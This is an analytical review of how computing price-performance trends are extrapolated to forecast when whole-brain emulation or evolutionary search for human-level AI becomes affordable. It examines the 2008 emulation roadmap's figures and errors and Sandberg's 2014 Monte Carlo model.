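# Hardware trends in forecasts of brain emulation and large-scale evolutionary search

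## How a hardware trend becomes a forecast date

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer model reproduces a particular brain's internal causal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. Evolutionary search is an existing technique in which a program repeatedly varies a population of candidates and keeps the best. Some researchers have asked whether a large enough search could produce human-level intelligence, as natural selection did. For either project, forecasters estimate how much computing it needs, compare that with what a given budget buys today, and extend a trend in the price of computing to find when that budget will buy enough.

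The case for emulation is that it requires knowing how a brain is put together but not why it works. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that an emulator needs only a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change. If both are correct, running the model produces the brain's large-scale activity. The argument assumes that an emulator can ignore detail below some level. A program that emulates an old computer tracks the bits in the computer's memory but ignores the currents in its circuits, and Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesized that brains have a similar cut-off somewhere above the single atom.

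*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the parallel argument for evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence blindly, so unless that took extraordinary luck, a search that applies as much selection on a fast enough computer should achieve comparable results, even if the programmers don't know how intelligence works. The condition about luck matters because any species able to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere. The programmers also have to supply a fitness function, the test that scores each candidate. Scoring a candidate mind plausibly means simulating its brain while it develops and learns, and this simulation uses most of the computing.

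In both arguments, computing power takes the place of understanding, and there are long records of its price. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that mass-market demand improves computers whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain, while much of brain scanning depends on research funding and small groups. An emulation also needs a scanned brain and a way to turn the scans into a model, and neither has a comparable trend. The hardware forecast therefore gives the earliest date at which a powerful enough computer becomes affordable, but the project may take longer.

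### Units and trends

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. Price-performance is the speed a dollar buys, measured in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks it for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that now do most large-scale computing for AI. Its figures have the usual limits of the measure, since they use each chip's theoretical peak speed and purchase price and leave out electricity and cooling.

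The quantities in these forecasts vary so widely that it is easier to compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A machine of 10^18 FLOP/s is three orders of magnitude faster than one of 10^15. A trend's doubling time is the number of years it takes to produce a twofold improvement, and its decade time, the roadmap's term, is the number of years it takes to produce a tenfold one. The decade time is 3.32 times the doubling time because 2^3.32 is about 10. A trend that doubles every two years therefore has a decade time of 6.64 years and improves by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year.

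Forecasters often call the trend "Moore's law", but strictly that law describes the number of components on a chip, not arithmetic speed. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component was roughly doubling every year, and he expected that pace to hold for at least ten years. He extrapolated from five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and in 1975 he lowered the future rate to a doubling every two years. A denser chip also doesn't have to cost less per component. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, argues that the cost of a given area of silicon now rises faster than the number of transistors that fit on it.

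Price-performance has still improved, partly because chip designers found other ways to increase speed. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted trends to Nvidia's datacenter chips released between 2007 and 2025. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, helped by circuits that Nvidia added for the matrix arithmetic used in AI. Release prices doubled every 5.03 years. In orders of magnitude, speed grew by 0.21 a year and price by 0.06, so speed per dollar grew by about 0.15 a year. This is almost exactly the two-year doubling in the popular version of Moore's law.

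The match fails when the precision, the number of bits that hold each number, changes. For 32-bit numbers, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed per dollar grew 31.3 percent a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. Growth was slower still for 64-bit numbers. These prices are not adjusted for inflation, so the real improvement was somewhat faster. A forecaster who uses a published trend has to ask whether the emulation or the search could run at the precision for which the trend was measured.

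### The formula

Let C be the speed that the project needs in FLOP/s, B its budget in dollars, p today's price-performance and D the decade time. The budget now buys B × p. After t years it buys B × p × 10^(t/D). Setting this equal to C and solving for t gives the formula behind the forecasts:

date = start year + D × log10(C / (B × p))

The logarithm is the compute gap, the number of orders of magnitude between the compute the project needs and what its budget buys today. Each order of magnitude takes one decade time to close, which is the time it takes for compute per dollar to grow tenfold.

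Suppose a project needs 10^18 FLOP/s, one of the roadmap's figures for a human brain, and has $1 million for hardware. According to *Chip performance per dollar*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. That unit multiplies operations by the bits in each number, so dividing by 16 gives p, about 8.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar at 16-bit precision. The budget therefore buys 8.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 1.06 orders of magnitude too little. At Epoch AI's growth rate since 2023, 49 percent a year, the decade time is 5.8 years, so the wait is about six years, to early 2032. The roadmap's more cautious trend, starting from 2007 prices, gave 2042. If the emulation needed 32-bit numbers, p would fall by at least half and the wait would grow by at least one doubling time, 1.7 years.

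### How errors move the date

Nobody knows C with any confidence, but the logarithm reduces the effect of errors in C on the date. Multiplying C by ten adds one to the gap, and so adds D years to the date. Sandberg and Bostrom used this to argue that exact numbers were unnecessary, since an extra order of magnitude adds only "circa 5 years". A larger budget makes the date earlier by the same rule. Raising it from $1 million to $1 billion subtracts three decade times, or 19.1 years at the 6.4-year decade time they used for ordinary commercial computers.

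A delay of five years per order of magnitude is small only if the hardware requirement is uncertain by a few orders of magnitude. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) calls hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because the necessary level of biological detail is unknown, and it cites the roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. If hardware improves tenfold every 6.4 years, the forecast dates for the two ends of that range are 96 years apart.

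An error in the trend matters more when the gap is larger. The wait is the decade time, D, multiplied by the gap in orders of magnitude, so an error of one year in D moves the date by one year for each order of magnitude. If D is 7 years instead of 6, the wait grows from 30 years to 35 for a gap of 5, and from 150 to 175 for a gap of 25. The roadmap's simpler emulations had gaps of about 5 in 2008, and Shulman and Bostrom's figures for evolution imply a range that includes 25.

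How well does anyone know D? Epoch AI earlier fitted a trend to 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. It judged anything below two years or above three implausible for that period. Those bounds look narrow, but their effect depends on the gap:

| Doubling time | Decade time | Wait for a gap of 5 | Wait for a gap of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
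| 2 years | 6.6 years | 33 years | 166 years |
| 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 42 years | 208 years |
| 3 years | 10.0 years | 50 years | 249 years |

The top and bottom rows differ by 17 years for the smaller gap and 83 for the larger. The statistical error of the fit, which puts the decade time between 7.45 and 9.04 years with 95 percent confidence, alone produces a spread of 8 years for the smaller gap and 40 for the larger. That interval covers only uncertainty about how fast prices fell in the past. Epoch AI finds a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips since 2023, which is already outside the two-to-three-year band, although it comes from a different measure, weighted by what buyers spent.

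Errors in C and in the doubling time can both be measured by how many years they move the forecast date. At a doubling time of 2.5 years, an error of one order of magnitude in C moves the date by 8.3 years. Misjudging the doubling time by six months has the same effect when the gap is 5 orders of magnitude, as does misjudging it by five weeks when the gap is 25. Work on the biological requirement is therefore most useful when the gap is small, and for a large gap most of the argument has to be about the trend.

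### Growing budgets and better software

The basic formula holds the budget and the software fixed. Neither has to stay fixed, and the extension is simple because growth factors multiply, which means that orders of magnitude add. If price-performance, budget and software efficiency each grow at a steady rate, the wait is

years = gap / (sum of the yearly growth rates in orders of magnitude)

If price-performance is the only term, the sum is 1/D, which gives the earlier formula. Software efficiency here means the reduction in computing needed for a fixed result as algorithms improve.

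AI training provides a check on the addition. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar grows by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, and the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5, or 0.54 orders. Adding the two gives a growth rate of 0.71 for the computing used in training, and the measured rate is 0.7. The chip trend starts in 2023 and the computing trend in 2020, so the agreement is less exact than it looks.

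Growth of that kind would bring the forecast dates much closer, but it can't continue for decades. At the recent rate, hardware progress alone closes a gap of 5 orders of magnitude in 29 years and a gap of 25 in about 145. Adding the growth in spending shortens these waits to 7 and 35 years. Spending that rises 3.5-fold every year grows by a factor of about 275,000 in a decade, so a project that began with $1 million a year would be spending $275 billion a year. Over 35 years the factor is about 10^19, which would take spending far beyond the size of any economy. A safer method is to estimate how large the budget could ever become and subtract that increase, in orders of magnitude, from the gap once. A thousandfold increase would reduce the gap of 5 to 2, which hardware progress closes in 12 years, and the gap of 25 to 22, which takes 127 years.

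Software could matter more than either if the rates seen in AI carried over. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. A tenfold gain each year, combined with the hardware trend, would close a gap of 25 orders of magnitude in about 21 years, compared with 53 years at the low end of the range and 13 at the high end.

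There are good reasons not to insert that number. It describes the training of AI models, where much of the gain may come from better data, which has no obvious counterpart in a faithful copy of a brain or a rerun of evolution. The terms may also not be independent. In one comparison that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Where software gains depend on scale in this way, part of the software rate comes from the growth in computing and would shrink if that growth slowed. Sandberg and Bostrom conservatively assumed no algorithmic improvement.

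### Rates and totals

The formula so far compares speeds. This suits an emulation, which has to keep pace with a living brain for as long as it runs (or run at half the pace on half the hardware). An evolutionary search eventually finishes, so it is more natural to measure the total number of FLOP it needs. Total FLOP equals speed multiplied by running time, so a machine running at 1 FLOP/s performs about 3.2 × 10^7 FLOP in a year.

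Forecasts of evolutionary search give computing requirements either as a speed, in FLOP/s, or as a total, in FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take a speed of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of advanced AI instead gives a total of about 10^41 FLOP. Completing that total in one year would take roughly 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s, which is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range. A reader who overlooked the units would place Cotra's figure near the top.

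When the requirement is a total amount of computation, the project can choose how long to run. A ten-year run needs a machine a tenth as fast as a one-year run does, so it can start one decade time sooner, but it takes nine years longer. If the project buys its hardware once, at the start, it finishes earliest with a run of D / 2.3 years, where D is the decade time in years. For a decade time of 8.3 years, that is 3.6 years.

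Epoch AI notes that Cotra's "FLOP per dollar" means the total computation a dollar can buy, while most hardware trends are expressed in FLOP/s per dollar. Converting between them requires an assumption about how long the hardware runs. At the end-2025 price, three years of continuous use at peak speed would yield about 8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar of purchase price, not counting the cost of electricity.

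## The 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation

Before 2008, forecasters usually used a single estimate of the whole brain's computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) extrapolated his from the retina, because he could compare it with robot vision programs. The retina seems to make about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second. He expected $1,000 computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

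Moravec's earlier figures were lower. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled starting from 10^12 in the 1970s and moving to 10^13 in the 1980s, when he expected a $10,000 computer to reach the goal by about 2020 or 2030. By the late 1990s he wanted ten times the speed at a tenth of the price. This raised the required speed per dollar a hundredfold, but his predicted date hardly changed because newer price data showed a faster trend.

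In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead counted connections, multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy this much computing around 2023. The growth rate in his formula itself increases, so the doubling time for computing per dollar keeps shrinking and is 11 months by 2023. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives separate requirements of 10^16 calculations per second for reproducing what the brain's regions do and 10^19 for simulating every neuron and connection in some detail. By the same formula, $1,000 would buy the larger amount in about 2031.

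Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, assumed 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which multiply to 2.5 × 10^17. He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12. A machine would reach the requirement in about 2015 if speed doubled every 12 months, or about 2024 if it doubled every 18 months. (These dates fit the unrounded product, while the rounded one gives 2014 and 2022.) Bostrom also wrote that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, so both of his dates fell after the period in which he trusted the trend.

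Moravec's figure is the lowest because it assumes efficient programs that perform the functions of groups of a thousand neurons. He thought his 1,000 instructions per second per neuron were probably too few to simulate an actual neuron. An emulation can't use that shortcut unless somebody knows what each group of neurons does, and emulation is attractive because it doesn't require that knowledge. The amount of computing therefore depends on how finely the emulation has to model the brain.

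### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap came out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. One of them, John Fiala, proposed a scale of levels of detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted. It has eleven steps, from abstract information processing at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Four of them matter most for the forecasts:

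- A spiking neural network (level 4) tracks when each neuron fires and the changing state of each synapse.
- An electrophysiological model (level 5) divides every neuron into short segments, called compartments, and calculates the voltages, currents and ion channels in each.
- A metabolome model (level 6) adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each compartment.
- A single-molecule model (level 10) follows the position of every molecule in the brain.

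Coarse models require the modeller to know what a brain region or a population of neurons does. Fine models rest on simpler physics but need far more computing. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still cites a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, from level 3, which averages over populations of neurons, to level 9, which tracks where protein complexes sit inside cells.

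An informal poll at the workshop put the necessary level at 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9, even if mature ones could later run at level 4 or 5. This is weak evidence, since the roadmap thanks only thirteen participants by name and the poll recorded only opinions. Even so, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* later used the same range, listing the requirements for levels 4, 5 and 6 as the roadmap's main estimates.

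Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part, later doubted that one level of detail would be enough for the whole brain. In a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, his "hunch" was that spike timing would often be enough but that some places would need finer modelling. Mixing levels doesn't necessarily save much computing. By the roadmap's figures, running 1 percent of the brain at the metabolome level would take 10^23 FLOP/s, ten times as much as running all of it at the electrophysiological level.

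Koene also said that those involved largely agreed the document wasn't really a roadmap, because it lacked a concrete plan for getting from brain to emulation. It concentrated on acquiring structural data and did not explicitly address system identification, working out a component's function from its input and output signals. Until someone identifies those functions, any estimate of the hardware needed to compute them is a guess.

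### Counting the operations

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many entities the emulation must update, how many operations each update takes and how many time steps make up a second. Multiplying these gives the computing speed needed to match a living brain's pace. They left out the simulated body and surroundings, which would need at most several hundred trillion FLOP/s.

The time step depends on the fastest process in the model. Some forms of learning depend on the order of spikes to within 5 milliseconds, so a spiking network gets 1,000 steps a second. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, so modeling them requires 10,000 steps a second. The table gives the roadmap's figures, including its estimate of the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power.

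| Level of detail | Entities | FLOP per entity | Steps per second | FLOP/s needed | Year, commodity trend | Year, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 per millisecond | 10^4 | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
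| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

Two of these rows give figures that do not match their own inputs. The inputs for the spiking network multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. The 10^18 figure would be correct for 10^14 synapses, a count that Moravec and Fiala both used.

The electrophysiology row contains a unit error. Its figure for each compartment comes from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who estimated that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard description of how ion channels produce a spike, take about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time. That is 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s, the figure that *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) also takes from him. For 10^15 compartments, the total is about 10^21 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom got 10^22 because they applied the 1,200 FLOP to each time step, and there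 are ten steps in a millisecond. Elsewhere in the roadmap they list almost the same model at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, because there they applied the 1,200 FLOP to each second.

An appendix to the roadmap lists simulations that provide a rough independent check. In 2006 Djurfeldt, Lundqvist and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons of six compartments each, joined by 11 billion synapses, on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. They used a nominal 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and one second of neural activity took 5,942 seconds to compute. Running the simulation in real time would have taken 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Most of the computation went into synapses, so it is reasonable to scale by synapse count, which gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^15 synapses. This is between the corrected figure and the published one.

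A simulation that Izhikevich reported in 2005 supports the published figure for the spiking network. He reported running 10^11 simple neurons with 10^15 randomly wired synapses on a cluster of 27 ordinary processors. Simulating one second took 49 days, or about 3.4 × 10^17 clock cycles across the cluster. If each cycle performed roughly one operation, the requirement is closer to 10^18 than to 10^19.

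These discrepancies matter more for the comparison between levels than for the dates themselves. Recalculating both rows from their inputs moves the commodity date for a spiking network from 2042 to 2049 and the one for electrophysiology from 2068 to 2061. The extra wait for the more detailed model falls from about 25 years to 13.

### Two trends, two sets of dates

The commodity trend describes ordinary computers. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted it to a long record of processor prices and found that instructions per second per inflation-adjusted dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years. Emulation needs floating-point operations (FLOP), and in their data FLOP/s grew slightly more slowly than instructions per second, so a tenfold gain in FLOP/s per dollar takes 6.4 years. Their formula starts from 2.33 × 10^6 FLOP/s per dollar in 2007, when $1 million bought 2.33 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Electrophysiology needs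 9.63 orders of magnitude more. At an unrounded 6.36 years per order of magnitude, that takes 61 years, until 2068. The same formula gives every date in the commodity column.

The supercomputer trend comes from the Top500 list, a ranking of the world's fastest machines. Their speed rose tenfold every 3.7 years between 1993 and 2008. The list doesn't include prices, so Sandberg and Bostrom used the price of one machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It cost roughly $100 million and had just reached about 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 10^7 FLOP/s per dollar.

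Sandberg and Bostrom called the supercomputer estimate optimistic, with good reason. They thought supercomputers had improved faster partly because each new machine had more processors. More processors usually cost more money, so some of the growth in speed probably reflects larger purchases. The speed of the largest machines grew tenfold every 3.7 years, but the speed a dollar buys probably takes longer to grow that much.

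The supercomputer dates also assume more than the $1 million on their label. At Roadrunner's price, $1 million bought about 10^13 FLOP/s in 2008, but the published dates follow only from a starting speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, the speed of the entire $100 million machine. The row for level 3 confirms this, because it needs 10^15 FLOP/s and has a supercomputer date of 2008, which the roadmap supports by citing Roadrunner. Starting from the speed that $1 million bought adds 7.4 years to every date in the column, moving electrophysiology from 2033 to 2041 and a spiking network from 2019 to 2026.

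This mismatch explains only part of the disagreement between the columns. The two dates for electrophysiology are about 34 years apart. The budget accounts for about 7 of those years, Roadrunner's better starting price for 3, and the faster trend for the remaining 24. The dates for single molecules are 90 years apart, and the trend accounts for 80 of those years.

### How firm the commodity trend was

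Sandberg and Bostrom gave the 5.6-year figure a range of 3.5 to 8.7 years, which they described as a 95 percent confidence interval. If those limits are used in their formula, electrophysiology becomes affordable for $1 million between 2045 and 2102.

The range is far wider than statistical error alone would give. Resampling the full price record gave a 95 percent interval of only 5.3 to 5.9 years for the decade time, which puts the date between 2065 and 2071. The wider limits match the results of fitting the trend to separate 20-year periods. Those fits clustered around decade times of 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years, with the slowest progress in the 1970s and 1980s. A forecaster who expects the next sixty years to match the well-measured long-run average can therefore quote a range of six or seven years, but allowing for another long slow or fast period widens it to almost sixty.

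Converting instructions to FLOP adds some further uncertainty. On Linpack, a benchmark that directly measures arithmetic on decimal numbers, performance per dollar took 7.7 years to grow tenfold, with an interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years. Starting from the same 2007 price, that rate gives a date of 2081.

### Larger budgets and other hardware

To account for a $1 billion "Manhattan project", Sandberg and Bostrom subtracted 19.1 years from the commodity dates and 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates. The 11.1-year adjustment counts most of the money twice, because the supercomputer dates already assume a machine costing $100 million. A billion dollars is ten times that, so the right adjustment is 3.7 years. With this correction, a billion-dollar electrophysiological emulation becomes affordable in 2030 rather than 2022.

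The next table recalculates the dates from the roadmap's formulas, keeping its published FLOP/s requirements.

| Level of detail | Commodity, $1 million, decade time 3.5 to 8.7 years | Supercomputer, true $1 million | Commodity, $1 billion | Supercomputer, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 2029 to 2062 | 2026 | 2023 | 2015 |
| Electrophysiology | 2045 to 2102 | 2041 | 2049 | 2030 |
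| Metabolome | 2057 to 2131 | 2052 | 2068 | 2041 |
| Single molecules | 2128 to 2309 | 2118 | 2182 | 2107 |

The choice of hardware could matter as much as the budget. In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned a debate over whether to count graphics chips, which seemed to offer 10^9 FLOP/s for about $0.20, roughly 2,000 times the price-performance in their commodity formula. If an emulation could use such chips fully, every date forecast for commodity hardware would move about 21 years earlier. They left this gain out of the main forecast because it depends on whether the chips suit emulation. Custom processors might gain another one or two orders of magnitude, but somebody would have to pay to design them.

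### Memory

An emulation also has to hold the state of the brain in working memory, which the roadmap tabulates separately. A spiking network needs 8 bytes for each of 10^15 connections, or 8,000 terabytes. An electrophysiological model needs 10,000 terabytes, a model of the metabolome needs a million, and a model of single molecules needs 3.1 × 10^14. Memory per dollar had been growing tenfold every 4.8 years. At that rate, $1 million would buy enough memory for either of the first two models in 2019, for the metabolome in 2029, and for single molecules in 2069.

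On both trends, the memory date for each level is no later than the processing date, so processing speed limits the forecast. The 2029 date for a metabolome emulation is when a project could afford to store it, not when anyone could run it.

Memory also has to be fast enough. The time to fetch an item from memory was improving tenfold only every 18.9 years. An emulation has to update most of its stored values at every time step, so a machine with enough memory and processing power could still spend much of its time waiting for data. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that designers might have to divide the work among many processors, each with its own memory, but communication between processors was already a major bottleneck in large neural simulations. None of the dates allows for delays from slow memory access or communication.

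### The conclusion and its conditions

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrophysiological models are enough, human brain emulation "should be possible before mid-century". The supercomputer trend supports this for every budget, with or without the corrections. The commodity trend supports it only for a billion-dollar project, for which it gives 2049, compared with 2068 for a $1 million project. The conclusion is therefore reasonable for a large, well-funded project, provided that level 4 or 5 is enough. At the metabolome level, which Fiala thought was probably the minimum the brain would require, only the billion-dollar supercomputer date falls before 2050.

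Smaller brains would be emulated earlier. If the computing needed is proportional to the number of synapses, a mouse emulation needs a thousandth as much as a human one and would become affordable 19 years earlier on the commodity trend and 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this interval would give society some warning, but that depends on computing being the last obstacle. If the last obstacle were scanning resolution or neuroscience instead, the hardware for a human emulation might already exist when the first animal emulation worked.

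The roadmap acknowledged that its inputs were weak. Nobody knew how many state variables an emulation needs or how much work each update takes, and the roadmap said algorithmic shortcuts might reduce that work drastically. It also predicted that exponential growth in computing would end at some point, more likely because of a weakening market than a technical barrier. Demand might fall, chip factories might become too expensive, or more efficient software might remove the reason to buy new machines. Consumer computing could also develop in ways that don't help emulation, for example by giving up speed for lower power use.

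The technical evidence Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed covered a much shorter period than their forecasts. The semiconductor industry's roadmap gave fairly confident projections up to 2016 and listed the research problems to solve by 2022. In a 2004 study, Erik DeBenedictis expected heat to be the main obstacle beyond the next 10 to 20 years and estimated that the largest machines after 2016 would reach 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP/s. That is enough for a spiking network, but it falls short of the emulation roadmap's published figure for electrophysiology and only just reaches the corrected one. Sandberg and Bostrom answered that progress in computing had already continued through several changes of technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. They listed candidates for the next change, most of them still laboratory devices or proposals. This argument is plausible for the dates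 in the 2030s and 2040s, but the dates after 2100 rest almost entirely on the fitted line.

Sandberg and Bostrom attached no probabilities to the dates in their roadmap, a point later writers have sometimes missed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) credits the roadmap with an estimate of about a 50 percent chance of emulation by 2064, but 2064 is the median date from a simulation that Sandberg published in 2014.

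## Sandberg's 2014 simulation of emulation arrival dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the roadmap's separate dates with a probability distribution. The Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the outcome and repeats this for 100,000 scenarios, so the spread of outcomes reflects the uncertainty in the inputs. It also assigns dates to brain scanning and neuroscience, so hardware is only one of three things that can delay an emulation.

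### What happens in one run

For each run, Sandberg drew a level of detail from a normal distribution centred near detailed electrophysiology, in line with the roadmap workshop, with a spread of one level. He then took the computing requirement for that level from the roadmap. Neighbouring levels can differ ten-thousandfold in the computing they need, so a spread of one level produces a wide range of computing requirements. The requirement covers processing, but not memory, for a single emulation running at the speed of a living brain.

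The run next draws a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Every tenfold range is equally likely, so the median is about $32 million. The budget stays fixed however late the emulation arrives.

The third draw is a hardware curve. Sandberg used a 2006 dataset by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, which records computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, so one MIPS is only roughly a million FLOP/s. For each run, Sandberg drew as many points as the dataset contains, with replacement, so some points appeared several times and others not at all. He then fitted a curve to them that is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale, on which computing per dollar improves slowly at first, then faster, then levels off at a ceiling. The hardware is ready when the curve, multiplied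 by the budget, reaches the requirement, which never happens if the ceiling is too low.

The remaining draws concern research. Serious work on scanning begins at a random time within 30 years. It then takes about a decade, with a standard deviation of ten years, because Sandberg regarded it as an engineering project comparable to sequencing the human genome. Work on turning scans into a running model starts at the same time, but its duration has a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg doubted that anyone could estimate the duration better, since researchers won't know which past projects the work resembles until they have made a good deal of progress.

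The emulation arrives once computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Suppose a run draws a budget of $30 million and a hardware curve that makes the required computing affordable in 2055. Research begins in 2030. Scanning takes 12 years, until 2042, and neuroscience takes 45, until 2075. Neuroscience finishes last, so the run records an arrival in 2075.

### The median and its condition

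In the runs that produce an emulation, the median arrival date is 2064. Emulation arrives before 2040 in 2.4 percent of these runs, by 2053 in a quarter and by 2080 in three quarters. Hardware is the last part to arrive in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

These dates leave out the 20 percent of runs in which hardware never becomes good enough. Counting those runs lowers the chance of an emulation by 2064 from 50 percent to 40 percent, and the chance reaches 50 percent only in about 2072. Sandberg didn't regard the 20 percent as a serious estimate of the chance of failure. The model assumes that the scientific problem has a solution, and he saw no way to estimate the probability that brains are not computable or that scans miss something essential.

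The units also contain an unexplained discrepancy. Sandberg wrote that an emulation needing more than 10^27 MIPS is unlikely to be feasible, and he described this as roughly the proteome level, which is level 7 on the roadmap's scale. But 10^27 MIPS is 10^33 instructions per second, and the roadmap requires only 10^30 FLOP/s even at level 9. His description would fit a figure of 10^27 FLOP/s. The error may affect only the label, but if the simulation itself compared requirements in FLOP/s with hardware in MIPS, it made every compute gap six orders of magnitude too large and its hardware dates decades too late.

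### Other data and another curve

Earlier versions of Sandberg's paper used data from the economist William Nordhaus, and the final version keeps those results in an appendix. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus measured speed in millions of standardised operations per second, or MSOPS. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) explains that this measure adjusts MIPS for the kind of instruction and converts the result to 32-bit units. Nordhaus considered one MSOPS about equal to one MIPS. A second appendix to Sandberg's paper replaces the S-curve with a plain exponential, which has no ceiling.

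| Hardware curve | Runs that never get enough hardware | First quarter arrive by | Median | Three quarters arrive by | Share of all runs that arrive by the median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee's data | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 40% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus's data | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | about 25% |
| Exponential | none | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | 50% |

Nordhaus's data lead to a much more pessimistic hardware forecast but a median arrival date five years earlier, because the median counts only successful runs. With low hardware ceilings, runs that require a demanding level of detail or have a small budget tend to fail altogether instead of succeeding late, which removes late dates from the distribution. If failed runs are included, the version using Nordhaus's data never reaches a 50 percent chance of emulation.

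The same adjustment makes hardware look more important. Hardware arrives last in 32 percent of cases with Nordhaus's data and 56 percent with Koh and Magee's. Both figures appear to cover only successful runs, since the Nordhaus version has more failures than hardware-limited cases. Adding the failures makes hardware the main obstacle in about two thirds of all runs with either dataset.

Replacing the S-curve with an exponential removes the ceiling but delays the median by 51 years, because an exponential uses one growth rate for the whole record and the slow early decades lower it. Nordhaus found that computing improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, and then by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. Sandberg's S-curve could steepen, so it followed the faster progress after 2000 before levelling off.

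Figures in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) allow an estimate of the size of this effect. In an extended version of Koh and Magee's data, MIPS per dollar grew by about 2.4 orders of magnitude in the 48 years before the 1940s and by 14.2 in the 74 years after 1940. The later growth averages a tenfold increase every 5.2 years. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced points along the whole path rises tenfold every 7.0 years and ends 1.6 orders of magnitude below the latest data. A forecast based on that line therefore starts too low and rises too slowly. Growth of 10 orders of magnitude beyond the latest data would take 52 years at the post-1940 rate and 81 years on the fitted line.

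Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, also found statistical evidence against exponential growth. Using Koh and Magee's data, they rejected a constant growth rate for all six measures of progress they examined, including computing speed per dollar. Doubling times had shrunk in every case. Several accelerating curves fitted the past about equally well but gave widely different projections, so they couldn't determine which was right. One of these curves reaches infinity at a finite date, so it must fail at some point.

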